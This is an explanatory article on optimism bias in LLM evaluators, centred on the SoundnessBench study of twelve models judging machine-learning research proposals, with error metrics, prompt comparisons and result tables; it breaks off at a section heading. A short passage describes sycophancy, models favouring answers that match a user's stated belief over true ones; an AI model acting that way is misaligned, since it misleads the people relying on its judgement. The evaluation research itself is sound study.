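# Optimism bias in LLM evaluators: why language models approve flawed research and what stricter prompts change

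## What an LLM evaluator does and how its errors are counted

An LLM evaluator is a large language model (LLM), like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that judges the quality or correctness of work such as a research proposal, a paper, a computer program or a student's answer. Many papers call it an LLM judge. Researchers have found that these evaluators often approve flawed research, and that telling them to be strict makes them also reject much of the sound research. Here, a study is sound if its methods can test its hypothesis and support its conclusions, even if it is dull or unoriginal.

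Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, gave twelve models a large set of machine-learning proposals, withheld the results, and asked whether each plan was sound. One proposal, FreeLM, describes a small language model meant to handle many tasks without extra training on each. The model would be trained on ordinary text and a pool of tasks rewritten as true-or-false statements, then compared on standard language tests with much larger models, such as GPT-3, that see few or no examples of each test. Reviewers of the original paper objected that the training pool contained data from the tests themselves, which made the comparison unfair. This overlap is visible in the proposal, because a later experiment removes four datasets from the training pool, and two of them, MRPC and RTE, are also tests in the main experiment. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all judged the plan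 sound, although GPT-5.4 listed concerns about fairness.

Another proposal describes a method for steering a model's behaviour with examples that must stay private. It adds random noise to the steering signal so that the steered model reveals little about any one example. The plan is to test the method on several models, compare it with non-private versions, and mount an attack that tries to detect planted examples. Reviewers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, gave the proposal 3.25 out of 4 for soundness, and the same three models approved it under the standard prompt, which sets no default verdict. Ho and colleagues' "aggressive" prompt tells the model to judge a proposal weak unless the evidence of rigour is clear and strong. GPT-5.4 approved none of the benchmark's 641 sound proposals under that prompt, so it must have rejected this one too.

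These mistakes harm different people. A research group that acts on the approval of FreeLM spends labour and computing time on an experiment that cannot settle its question, and the result later misleads readers who trust it. Rejecting the privacy method harms the people who proposed it and anyone who would have used it. That loss is also harder to notice, because a rejected idea produces nothing to check, while an approved one leads to an experiment in which someone may find the fault.

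### Where people use LLM evaluators

LLM evaluators are attractive because they save human labor. For *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) needed human experts to label the feedback that five language models had written on 366 faulty student programs, which they estimate took 200 person-hours. Another language model can do such a job in far less time. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists large-scale benchmarking, continuous monitoring and quick iteration among the uses that LLM judges make possible, and adds that many pipelines treat the judge's output as the truth.

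Screening research ideas is one of the newer uses of LLM evaluators. Automated research agents such as The AI Scientist propose hypotheses, write code, run experiments and draft papers with little human oversight. An agent that chooses badly which ideas to test will carry out flawed studies faster than people could. Ho and colleagues gave this risk as their reason for building their benchmark.

In peer review, the evaluator reads a finished manuscript. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) observed that review systems were increasingly using language models, although the models' ability to pinpoint errors had been little studied. Journals have begun to use AI reviewers anyway. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) points to an agreement under which the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society add assessments from Refine.ink, a commercial AI reviewer, to their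 submission process.

Code review is a narrower task. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave models a written requirement and a program and asked whether the program met the requirement. The models had no tests to run. LLM evaluators also grade exam-style answers, check feedback to students, and decide whether an agent that operates a computer has finished its task.

### Four outcomes and the rates that summarise them

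If every piece of work is either sound or flawed, and the evaluator either approves or rejects it, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Evaluator approves | Evaluator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Work is sound** | True approval (TA) | False rejection (FR) |
| **Work is flawed** | False approval (FA) | True rejection (TR) |

FreeLM belongs in the bottom left cell. The privacy method, under the aggressive prompt, belongs in the top right.

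Each row yields a recall and an error rate, which add up to 100%. High-soundness recall is the share of sound work that the evaluator approves, TA / (TA + FR), and the false-rejection rate is the share it rejects. Low-soundness recall is the share of flawed work that the evaluator rejects, TR / (TR + FA), and the false-approval rate is the share it approves. Other papers call these two recalls sensitivity and specificity, or true-positive rate and true-negative rate.

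Counting an evaluator's errors requires knowing which work is sound. This was fairly easy for Jin and Chen, who paired a correct program with a faulty one for each task. For research proposals, reviewers or other experts supply the labels, and they can be wrong. An evaluator that disagrees with a wrong label is counted as making an error even though its judgment was right.

Accuracy is the most familiar summary, the share of all verdicts that are right: (TA + TR) divided by the total. Macro F1 gives the two classes equal weight. For each class, F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of verdicts of that kind that are right (of all approvals, say, the share that went to sound work). Written in terms of the table:

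$$F1_{\text{sound}} = \frac{2\,TA}{2\,TA + FA + FR}, \qquad F1_{\text{flawed}} = \frac{2\,TR}{2\,TR + FA + FR}$$

$$\text{Macro } F1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(F1_{\text{sound}} + F1_{\text{flawed}}\right)$$

In an invented example of what these summaries can hide, two evaluators each judge the same 100 proposals, 50 sound and 50 flawed.

| | Lenient evaluator | Strict evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| True approvals | 45 | 25 |
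| False rejections | 5 | 25 |
| False approvals | 25 | 5 |
| True rejections | 25 | 45 |
| High-soundness recall | 90% | 50% |
| Low-soundness recall | 50% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Macro F1 | 69% | 69% |

The two evaluators have the same accuracy and Macro F1, but anyone choosing a filter for an expensive laboratory would prefer one to the other. They are equally good at telling sound from flawed work and differ only in how much evidence they require before approving. Signal detection theory measures the first property with d′ and the second with c. *OSReward* (2026), a study of evaluators for computer-use agents, plots each evaluator's recall on both classes because accuracy doesn't show whether the errors are mostly wrong approvals or wrong rejections.

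Accuracy also depends on the mix of sound and flawed proposals in the pool. With 90 sound proposals and 10 flawed ones, the lenient evaluator scores 86% and the strict one 54%. If the mix is reversed, the same lenient evaluator scores 54% and the strict one 86%. Macro F1 partly corrects for this when the pool is very unbalanced. A program that approved everything in the pool of 90 sound and 10 flawed proposals would reach 90% accuracy but a Macro F1 of only 47%.

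In the student-feedback data of Jain and colleagues, about 7.5% of the items were invalid. Most of the models they tested recognised more than 96% of the valid items but less than 25% of the invalid ones. An evaluator at exactly 96% and 25% would judge about 91% of the items correctly while approving three quarters of the invalid ones.

A related trap is to read the approval rate as a measure of the work. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the relation, which in the terms used here is

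$$\text{share approved} = \theta \times \text{high-soundness recall} + (1-\theta) \times \text{false-approval rate}$$

where θ is the share of the pool that is sound. For the lenient evaluator above this is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 70%, when only half of the proposals are sound. The 20 surplus approvals equal the false approvals minus the false rejections (25 − 5), so the gap between the approval rate and the true share of sound work does indicate which way an evaluator leans. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) measures leniency in this way, as the judge's acceptance rate minus that of human raters, and keeps it separate from accuracy. The separation is necessary because the two errors cancel: an evaluator with 20 of each has no gap at all and 40 wrong verdicts.

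### When "positive" means that a flaw turned up

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" are common in this literature but easy to misread, because their meaning depends on which class is called positive. Ho and colleagues make "sound" the positive class, so their false positive is a flawed proposal that a model approved. Jin and Chen do the same with correct code, and Jain and colleagues with valid feedback.

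Papers on error detection usually define false positives the other way round. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker on GPT-5 that searches published AI papers for mistakes. Human experts reviewed 316 of its reports and confirmed 263. The other 53 were false positives, because the passages they criticized were correct. Litvak uses the term in the same sense, and *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) counts every problem that a model reports as a positive prediction. So a warning about "many false positives" can mean that a model is too lenient or that it finds too much fault, depending on which definition the paper uses.

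Swapping the labels does not quite make error-detection studies comparable with studies of verdicts, because the former score single complaints and the latter score whole pieces of work. A reviewer can make a baseless complaint about a paper and still be correct to reject it if the paper has some other, real defect.

Many of these studies also measure only one of the two kinds of error. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and counted how many each system found, but could not check whether the systems' other comments were justified. A system that flagged everything would score well on such a test, and Litvak noticed that the systems that caught more errors tended to raise more issues overall. Measuring both kinds of error requires reliably labeled examples of both sound and flawed work.

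From here on, a false approval means that an evaluator judged flawed work sound, and a false rejection means that it judged sound work flawed, whichever words a source uses. An unfounded complaint is a baseless criticism of a single passage.

### The name "optimism bias" and its neighbours

In May 2025, D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch applied the phrase "optimism bias" in *YESciEval* to LLM evaluators that scored answers to scientific questions. They described the bias as "favoring positive engagement over critical assessment" and cited Villaflor and colleagues (2022) for the term. Two months later, *GUIDE* (2025), a paper on advising researchers about their ideas, used the term for language models whose average ratings were higher than those of human reviewers. In May 2026, Ho and colleagues used it for the lopsided errors they found in yes-or-no verdicts on soundness. Under the standard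 prompt, the twelve models approved, on average, 74.0% of the flawed proposals.

These uses overlap but differ. An evaluator that adds a point to every score is optimistic in *GUIDE*'s sense, but it may still rank papers well, and a higher pass mark would correct for the added point. In the sense that matters for soundness, an evaluator has an optimism bias if it makes false approvals much more often than false rejections. Comparing error rates is safer than comparing raw counts, which depend on how much flawed work is in the pool.

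Optimism bias has a much older meaning in psychology, where it is the tendency to overestimate the chance of good outcomes and underestimate the chance of bad ones, a finding that goes back to Weinstein (1980). *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tested language models for this bias by asking how likely an event was to happen to an abstract subject and then to the model itself. *OptimismBench* (2026) examined the probability judgements of 16 models and found 14 of them optimistic; only Anthropic's frontier models leaned towards pessimism. Yet Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, approved about 72% of the flawed proposals that Ho and colleagues gave it under the standard prompt. The two papers may have tested different versions, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to treat optimistic forecasting and lenient reviewing as the same trait.

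"Leniency bias" is the older name for an evaluator's tendency to approve flawed work. *Judging the Judges* (2024), a study of LLMs that mark answers, describes it with a simple probability model. The judge applies the marking criteria correctly with probability P_c. Otherwise it guesses, saying "correct" with probability P_+ whatever the answer. A right answer therefore passes with probability P_c + (1 − P_c)P_+, and a wrong one with probability (1 − P_c)P_+. If P_c is 0.6 and P_+ is 0.9, the judge passes 96% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones. A higher P_+ means a more lenient judge, but leniency causes errors only when the judge guesses. *OSReward* also uses "leniency bias" for evaluators that accept unfinished computer tasks as successes. Jain and colleagues prefer "agreeableness bias", which they define as a high true-positive rate together with a low true-negative rate. This is equivalent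 to high recall on high-soundness work and low recall on low-soundness work, so it is very close to what Ho and colleagues call optimism bias. Some evaluators are too strict instead. Jin and Chen found that models often reject correct programs, which they call over-correction.

Agreeableness differs from sycophancy, which is a tendency to agree with what the user has said they believe. Sharma and colleagues (2023), whom Ho and colleagues cite, found that language models can favour an answer that matches the user's stated belief over a true one. The standard prompt of *SoundnessBench* includes no user opinion. It gives the model a hypothesis, an experimental plan and a description of the two possible verdicts, and the model still approves most of the flawed plans. Adding an opinion to the prompt could separate the two faults. If the prompt says that the user thinks a proposal is hopeless,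 a sycophantic evaluator should reject more often, even when the proposal is good, while a merely optimistic one should approve about as often as before. A model can have both faults, and an author who asks a chatbot to confirm that a cherished plan is sound may well encounter both.

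## How SoundnessBench collected sound and flawed research proposals

Flawed research proposals are hard to collect because research groups seldom publish the plans they turn down. Ho and colleagues therefore took machine-learning papers that experts had already reviewed, removed the results, and treated what remained as the proposal. ICLR suits this method because it makes its submissions and reviews public.

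### From 35,209 papers to 1,099 proposals

Ho and colleagues started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026 and their 137,940 reviews, about four per paper. They first removed papers whose reviewers were unsure of their judgement or disagreed with one another.

Ho and colleagues then turned the reviewers' scores into labels. ICLR reviewers score each paper on several criteria, including soundness. For soundness, reviewers in 2024 rated the technical claims, the methodology, and "whether the central claims of the paper are adequately supported with evidence", according to a copy of the question in reviewer-arena, a Hugging Face repository. The scale was 1 (poor), 2 (fair), 3 (good), and 4 (excellent). ICML, another large machine-learning conference, used the same wording and scale that year. The team labeled papers with a mean soundness score of 3 or more as high-soundness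 and those with a mean of 2 or less as low-soundness, and dropped the rest.

The average score is 3.22 in the high class and 1.77 in the low class. With four reviewers, a typical sound paper would get roughly three scores of "good" and one "excellent", and a typical flawed paper three of "fair" and one "poor". So "flawed" in this benchmark usually means that reviewers found the work mediocre, and few of these papers got the lowest score from every reviewer.

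Next, a language model read each paper and wrote its research plan in the format that The AI Scientist-v2 uses for its own ideas. The plan has a hypothesis of one or two sentences, a summary of related work, a list of experiments with their methods and metrics, and any limitations stated in the paper. Ho and colleagues told the model to copy the paper's wording where possible and to leave out anything it was unsure of. They banned measured results and phrases such as "we show" or "outperforms" from the hypothesis, but allowed "we propose" and "we hypothesize". The models under test later received only the hypothesis and the experiments, without the title.

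The last step checked each extracted plan against its source paper, because the model might have made parts of it up. GPT-5.4 split the hypothesis and experiments into atomic claims, which are statements that can be checked individually, such as that a study estimates its parameters by maximum likelihood. For each claim, a search retrieved relevant passages from the paper, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered yes or no on whether they directly supported it. A proposal stayed in the benchmark if at least 70% of its claims had support, so one with 17 claims could contain five unsupported ones and still pass.

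This check catches claims that the extraction invented, but not details that it left out. If the extraction omits a control experiment described in the paper, the proposal can still get a perfect support score because the paper supports every remaining claim. The missing control may make a sound study look careless. An omission can also hide a fault. For instance, FreeLM's unfair comparison would not be visible if the extraction had dropped a few dataset names. The check also relies on an LLM evaluator, which could be too lenient, although finding a statement in a passage is much easier than judging a study's design.

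The finished benchmark has 641 high-soundness and 458 low-soundness proposals, about 3% of the papers in the starting pool. The 42% share of low-soundness proposals results from the filters and cut-offs, so it doesn't show how common flawed research is at ICLR or elsewhere.

### One sound proposal and one flawed one

The high-soundness example in Ho and colleagues' paper concerns Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting flexible curves to data. A Gaussian process uses a formula called a kernel to describe how closely the values at two points are related. Researchers often want to interpret the kernel's parameters. Qaqish and Li (2025), in *Identifiability for Gaussian Processes with Holomorphic Kernels*, give the example of studies that measure gene activity across a piece of tissue, where the estimated parameters help to pick out genes whose activity varies from place to place.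 Interpreting the parameters this way makes sense only if they are identifiable. If two different settings would produce exactly the same distribution of data, researchers cannot tell which one is right, however much data they collect.

The proposal hypothesizes that a mathematical property of some kernels, being holomorphic around zero, can be used to determine which of their parameters are identifiable. Earlier work had mostly covered Matérn kernels, a different family. The first experiment generates artificial data from five kinds of kernel, in samples of 500 to 5,000 points, and estimates the parameters. It repeats this 100 times to see whether the estimates converge as the samples grow. The second experiment does the same for a combined kernel with ten parameters, modelled on a well-known record of atmospheric carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa. Artificial data suit these experiments because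 the experimenter knows the true parameters and can compare the estimates with them. The paper's mean soundness score was 3.25, and the paper supported all 17 of the proposal's atomic claims.

Even this plan requires an evaluator to take something on trust, because its main contribution is a theory and the proposal doesn't include the proofs. The experiments can only support the theory. According to the proposal, identifiable parameters do not guarantee that the estimates converge, so a failure to converge would not refute it. The ICLR reviewers could read the proofs, but someone with only the proposal must decide whether a plausible theorem and a sensible simulation are enough.

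The low-soundness example is easier for readers to judge for themselves. It proposes changing a neural network's activation function, a simple formula applied to the numbers passing through each layer. A common choice, ReLU, turns every negative number into zero. The proposal would use the absolute value instead, so −3 becomes 3. Its hypothesis is that this preserves information from negative inputs and gives "more individualized representations", which should make the network better suited to generating images and perhaps less prone to overfitting, which means learning the training examples too closely.

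All three planned experiments use MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The first two train small networks to recognise the digits and compare the absolute value with ReLU and with Leaky ReLU, a variant that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. The third trains an autoencoder, which compresses an image and reconstructs it, and relies on a visual comparison of the resulting pictures.

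This plan has baselines and sensible accuracy measures, but they do not test its main idea. It never defines "individualized" or proposes a way to measure it, and the claim about generating images depends on looking at digits from a single easy dataset. The reasoning behind the hypothesis is also weak, because the absolute value keeps the size of a negative input but loses its sign, so 3 and −3 become the same number. The paper's soundness score was 1.0, the lowest possible, so its flaws are much more obvious than those of the average flawed proposal in the benchmark.

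### What reviewers knew that a proposal leaves out

The labels are based on reviewers' scores for full papers, but the models judge only proposals. Reviewers saw the results, proofs, figures and quality of the writing, any of which may have affected their scores. Soundness also depends partly on whether the evidence supports the central claims, which no one can know before the experiments have run. Ho and colleagues therefore describe the benchmark as a measure of how much of the reviewers' soundness judgement one can recover from the proposal alone.

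Some flaws are easier to see in a proposal than others. One low-soundness proposal, MUTUD, is to train a speech-processing model on both sound and video and then run it on only one of them. The hypothesis is that this model will perform better than one trained on a single kind of input and need less computation than one that uses both. ICLR's reviewers complained of unfair comparisons and missing analyses, and some also found the idea unoriginal. One weakness is plain from the proposal, which lists only measures of output quality and none of computation. The unfairness is harder to see because the plan includes a sound-only model with the same number of parameters, which looks like a careful control. Originality has no bearing on soundness, but reviewers who already disliked the paper for lacking it may have given lower soundness scores.

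The review form may also have changed during the five years. Ho and colleagues have presentation scores only from 2024 onwards, so reviewers who scored soundness in 2022 and 2023 may have been answering a somewhat different question from the one quoted above.

The first version of the paper tested the labels with a small audit. Two annotators checked proposals from a balanced set of 60 for leaked results and judged whether each label was defensible. They found no leak in 92.3% of their checks and a defensible label in 84.6%. Neither percentage is a whole number out of 60, so both seem to come from a part of the set that was complete at the time. The annotators could also consult the source paper, so the audit could not show whether the proposal alone justified the label.

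### Twelve researchers judge 327 proposals

The current version of the paper adds a better test, in which twelve researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the same text that the models receive, with one researcher per proposal. Ho and colleagues published percentages rather than a table of the labels. The counts below were calculated from those percentages and not checked against the released data.

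| | Expert: sound | Expert: flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ICLR label: sound** | 69 | 50 | 119 |
| **ICLR label: flawed** | 17 | 191 | 208 |
| **Total** | 86 | 241 | 327 |

The two sources agree on 260 of the 327 proposals, or 79.5%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because both sources call most of these proposals flawed. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that would be expected if each source handed out its own number of "sound" and "flawed" labels at random:

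$$p_e = \frac{208}{327}\cdot\frac{241}{327} + \frac{119}{327}\cdot\frac{86}{327} \approx 0.565$$

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.795 - 0.565}{1 - 0.565} \approx 0.53$$

The experts and the ICLR labels had a kappa of 0.53, about halfway between chance agreement (0) and perfect agreement (1). Researchers usually call this moderate agreement. It shows that a proposal contains information about the soundness of the finished paper, but the experts and the labels still disagreed on one proposal in five.

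The two sources may agree less often across the whole benchmark than on the 327 proposals, because flawed proposals, on which they mostly agree, make up 64% of the 327 but only 42% of all 1,099. If the 327 are typical of their classes, agreement on the full benchmark would be about 72%, with a kappa of about 0.46.

The experts disagreed mostly with the "sound" labels. They upheld 191 of the 208 "flawed" labels (92%) but only 69 of the 119 "sound" labels (58%). Reviewers may have seen convincing results or proofs that the proposal lacks, or the extraction may have dropped details that made a study look careful. The experts may also have applied a stricter standard, and one person's opinion is less stable than the average of four. These explanations are hard to separate with only one expert per proposal. If two or three experts had judged each proposal independently, their agreement with each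 other would show how much of the dispute comes from individual taste and how much from missing information.

Of the benchmark's two main findings, the better supported is that models approve flawed proposals. It depends on the "flawed" labels, which the experts nearly always confirmed, and the models still approve most of the proposals that both the experts and ICLR judged flawed. The other finding, that strict prompts make models reject sound proposals, depends on the "sound" labels, and the experts disputed 42% of those. Some of the apparent false rejections may therefore be correct judgements of an unconvincing plan.

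Ho and colleagues repeated the strict test on proposals from the sound papers that ICLR had selected for a talk or other distinction. The models rejected 61.3% of these on average, compared with 63.8% of all sound proposals, so weak papers in the "sound" class probably do not account for the rejections. The test does not rule out the possibility that good papers yield thin proposals, because ICLR's committees also chose those papers after reading them in full. The proposals labeled sound by both sources are better evidence on that point, although there are only 69 of them.

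The experts judged the same short plans as the language models and approved only 86 of 327, about 26%. The details missing from these plans therefore do not force an evaluator to be lenient.

### Limits of the benchmark

Measured against the ICLR labels, the twelve researchers correctly identified 92% of the low-soundness proposals and 58% of the high-soundness ones. These scores do not show the best that human experts could do, because the labels partly reflect information the researchers lacked, and nobody has measured how well a panel of experts could do with discussion or more time. A model that matched the labels more closely than the researchers did might be a better judge of proposals, or it might only be better at guessing what reviewers like.

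Ho and colleagues removed papers with middling scores and papers that divided their reviewers. This made the labels more reliable, but it also made the task easier and left out the cases where people most need help. When a research group chooses among its own ideas, many of its plans will fall between "fair" and "good", and the benchmark doesn't test whether evaluators can judge those plans or rank them usefully. The 260 proposals on which experts and reviewers agree are an even more selective set, and 73% of them are flawed.

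Every proposal is about machine learning and comes from one conference. The benchmark covers 16 subfields, but many share practices such as comparing a new method with older ones on public datasets and removing its parts one by one to see which matter. A flawed plan in biology or the social sciences may fail for other reasons, such as a biased sample of patients or a survey question that measures the wrong thing. Ho and colleagues say the benchmark must cover such fields before anyone draws conclusions about scientific soundness in general.

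## Error rates under the standard and the aggressive prompt

Ho and colleagues ran each of their twelve models on the benchmark under two prompts. In both, the model reads the hypothesis and the experiments, writes a step-by-step justification, and then gives a verdict of either "low" or "high" with a confidence score from 1 to 5. They kept the sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies by chance, at a low 0.2, so large changes in a model's verdicts must come from the instructions.

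### The wording of the two prompts

The main differences are the role the model plays, the default verdict, and the treatment of missing information.

| | Standard prompt | Aggressive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Role** | An expert machine-learning researcher and peer reviewer | A strict area chair "applying an aggressive rigor filter" |
| **When to answer "low"** | The hypothesis is vague or trivial, the experiments lack controls or baselines, the metrics are weak, or the method has fundamental flaws | Always, unless there is "clear, concrete, and compelling evidence of rigorous methodology" |
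| **When to answer "high"** | The hypothesis is clear and meaningful, and the experiments are rigorous and controlled, with appropriate baselines and suitable metrics | Only if the plan is explicitly strong on its hypothesis, controls, baselines, metrics and credibility, and the case is unambiguous |
| **Missing information** | No rule | "If information is incomplete or ambiguous, prefer low" |

An area chair is the conference official who weighs a paper's reviews and recommends whether to accept it. The new role probably matters less than the new default, which decides borderline cases. Under the standard prompt, "low" requires a definite fault and "high" requires a list of virtues. Many proposals have some of each, and the model must decide how to rate them. GPT-5.4 treated FreeLM, the proposal with the unfair comparison, as such a case. It listed concerns about fairness, noted that it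 had only two options, and judged the plan closer to "high". Under the aggressive prompt, the model must rate a plan "low" when in doubt.

The rule on missing information is especially severe for this benchmark because every proposal is a short extract from a full paper. The aggressive prompt also lists faults to penalise, such as weak baselines, vague methods and an unclear evaluation protocol. Neither prompt tells the model that the text is an extract from a paper that may have contained more detail.

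Because all of this changes at once, the comparison can't show which instruction causes the rejections. A third prompt that changed only the default verdict would help to separate their effects. A smaller problem is that the standard prompt describes the two verdicts as a "weak" and a "strong scientific contribution", which could lead the model to consider an idea's importance, although the labels come from soundness scores alone. Ho and colleagues do not claim that these are the best possible lenient and strict prompts.

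### Results for the twelve models

The models come from Meta (LLaMA), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude). All figures are percentages. "Flawed rejected" is low-soundness recall, and "sound approved" is high-soundness recall.

| Model | Flawed rejected, standard | Flawed rejected, aggressive | Sound approved, standard | Sound approved, aggressive | Macro F1, standard | Macro F1, aggressive |
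|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 2.0 | 39.3 | 99.4 | 76.1 | 38.9 | 57.5 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 13.8 | 50.2 | 84.6 | 45.8 | 44.6 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.6 | 83.8 | 92.5 | 32.4 | 55.1 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 26.6 | 95.6 | 90.6 | 16.8 | 56.3 | 44.7 |
| GPT-4o | 5.5 | 87.1 | 98.9 | 25.0 | 42.3 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.7 | 100.0 | 76.6 | 0.2 | 63.8 | 29.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6 | 100.0 | 74.6 | 0.0 | 69.7 | 29.5 |
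| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.8 | 73.4 | 98.4 | 55.1 | 49.8 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.7 | 76.4 | 98.1 | 60.4 | 54.5 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.0 | 89.1 | 96.1 | 35.9 | 58.4 | 57.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.2 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 18.8 | 65.3 | 46.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2 | 72.2 | 97.2 | 66.4 | 60.5 | 68.6 |
| **Mean** | **26.0** | **80.1** | **91.8** | **36.1** | **54.9** | **51.0** |

The last figure is the average of the twelve rows. Ho and colleagues print 49.3 there, which their own rows do not produce.

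Under the standard prompt, the average model approves 74.0% of the flawed proposals, and nine of the twelve models approve more than 70%. LLaMA-3.3-70B and GPT-4o approve nearly every proposal. GPT-5.4 is the exception, with about 162 false approvals and 163 false rejections, so it approves almost as many proposals as are labeled sound. It has little optimism bias under this prompt but gets three in ten verdicts wrong.

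Models are lenient in every part of the benchmark. Among subfields with more than ten proposals, they approve between about 50% of flawed work (applications to neuroscience and cognitive science) and 89% (applications to vision, audio and language). By year, the approval rate ranges from 67% (2022) to 80% (2023), with no steady trend.

The aggressive prompt makes every model reject more flawed proposals and more sound ones. The average false-approval rate falls to 19.9%, and average high-soundness recall falls to 36.1%. But approval rates still vary widely between models. Under the aggressive prompt, LLaMA approves about 70% of the whole benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 about half, Qwen3.5-122B about 12%, and GPT-5.4 none of it. A laboratory that kept its strict prompt but replaced its model could therefore approve a very different share of proposals.

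The aggressive prompt mostly helps models that were lenient under the standard prompt. Macro F1 rises for six models and falls for six. All five models that rejected less than 20% of the flawed proposals under the standard prompt improve, but only one of the other seven does (Claude Opus 4.6). Mean Macro F1 falls because GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini lose 40 and 34 points. Across the other ten models, it rises from 52.6 to 55.2. The average decline is therefore weak evidence that strict prompts make evaluators worse in general.

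The models judged proposals poorly under both prompts. None was right on more than 71% of them, while approving every proposal would be right on 58%. Ho and colleagues also tried a rule based only on a proposal's length. It rejected 58.5% of the flawed proposals and approved 63.3% of the sound ones, which works out to a Macro F1 of about 61, higher than the models' average under either prompt. The comparison somewhat favors the rule, because they used the labels to set its cut-off halfway between the average lengths of flawed and sound proposals.

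### The averages as counts of proposals

Applied to the benchmark's 458 flawed and 641 sound proposals, the mean rates give the following picture of an average model.

| | Standard prompt | Aggressive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| False approvals | 339 | 91 |
| False rejections | 52 | 410 |
| All wrong verdicts | 391 | 501 |
| Share of approved proposals that are sound | 63% | 72% |
| Share of rejected proposals that are flawed | 69% | 47% |

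The aggressive prompt prevents 248 false approvals and adds 358 false rejections, so the average model rejects about 1.4 additional sound proposals for each additional flawed one it catches. That may be worthwhile for someone with 1,099 ideas and money for 50 experiments, because more than enough sound proposals still get through and a somewhat smaller share of the approved proposals is flawed.

Screening raises the share of sound proposals only modestly, from 58% in the full benchmark to 63% among those approved under the standard prompt and 72% among those approved under the aggressive prompt. Rejections become less informative as they become more common. Under the standard prompt, a model seldom rejects a proposal, and about seven in ten of its rejections are right. Under the aggressive prompt, more than half of the rejected proposals are sound, so a researcher learns very little about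 a plan from its rejection.

### GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6

GPT-5.4 has the best Macro F1 of any model under the standard prompt and the worst under the aggressive one. Its written justifications may explain why. Ho and colleagues reproduce its standard-prompt response to the private steering method, one of the sound proposals. GPT-5.4 objected that the plan did not explain how to account for the privacy lost over repeated evaluations, did not bound the signals to which it adds noise, and did not vary the amount of noise systematically. It judged these gaps "moderate rather than fundamental" and approved the plan.

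The aggressive prompt removes that last step. Once every gap counts against a proposal, a model that finds gaps thoroughly will reject almost any proposal a few paragraphs long. This explanation fits the result, but Ho and colleagues did not test it or publish any of the justifications GPT-5.4 wrote under the aggressive prompt. Under the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 separates sound from flawed proposals fairly well, so the result can't be due to a complete inability to tell them apart.

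Claude Opus 4.6 changes less under the aggressive prompt. Its Macro F1 rises from 60.5 to 68.6, but its total number of errors stays almost the same. Under the standard prompt it makes about 329 false approvals and 18 false rejections, for a total of 347 errors. Under the aggressive prompt it makes about 127 false approvals and 215 false rejections, for a total of about 343. Macro F1 rises because it weights the two classes equally, and the F1 for flawed proposals rises from a low 43 to 66, while the F1 for sound proposals falls only from 78 to 71.

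The two combinations with the highest Macro F1 in the table are GPT-5.4 with the standard prompt (69.7) and Claude Opus 4.6 with the aggressive prompt (68.6). Swapping the prompts would lower Opus's score by 8 points and GPT-5.4's by 40. These differences would be hard to predict from the wording of the prompts, so a prompt that works on one model needs to be tested again before it is used on another.

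### The same verdicts scored against expert labels

Ho and colleagues computed all these rates by treating the ICLR labels as correct. They also scored the models against the twelve researchers' verdicts on the 327 proposals that the researchers judged from the text alone. For this comparison, they used the same model answers and changed only the labels. Each cell below gives the mean under the standard prompt, then the mean under the aggressive prompt.

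| Labels and proposals | Share flawed | False-approval rate | High-soundness recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR labels, all 1,099 | 42% | 74.0% → 19.9% | 91.8% → 36.1% | 54.9 → 51.0 |
| ICLR labels, the 327 | 64% | 65.3% → 15.8% | 83.5% → 26.7% | 50.5 → 52.0 |
| Expert labels, the 327 | 74% | 64.8% → 15.0% | 91.1% → 32.5% | 48.9 → 56.5 |
| Both labels agree, 260 | 73% | 63.3% → 14.4% | 92.0% → 33.0% | 50.3 → 57.2 |

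Models were still lenient under the standard prompt when the labels changed. On average, they approved 63.3% of the proposals that both the ICLR reviewers and an independent expert considered flawed. LLaMA approved 95% of these proposals and GPT-5.4 about 25%.

The 327 proposals are not quite typical of the benchmark. With the ICLR labels unchanged, the models approve a smaller share of them than of the full set, in both classes and under both prompts. The models evidently rate these proposals a little lower, so their exact percentages may not apply to the other 772.

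Under the aggressive prompt, Macro F1 falls on the whole benchmark but rises by 7.6 points against the expert labels. The two cases differ most in their mix of sound and flawed proposals, because the experts judged 74% of their proposals to be flawed. Recalls are similar in both cases, and the aggressive prompt still rejects most of the sound proposals, so the rise does not show that the experts' judgments support the strict prompt.

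A rough calculation from the published recalls suggests that if 42% of the proposals were flawed instead of 74%, and every model kept its recalls against the expert labels, the mean Macro F1 would fall under the aggressive prompt from about 61 to about 51. The rise therefore comes from having many more flawed proposals in the pool, not from the experts' opinions of individual proposals.

### Why a pool with more flawed work favours the aggressive prompt

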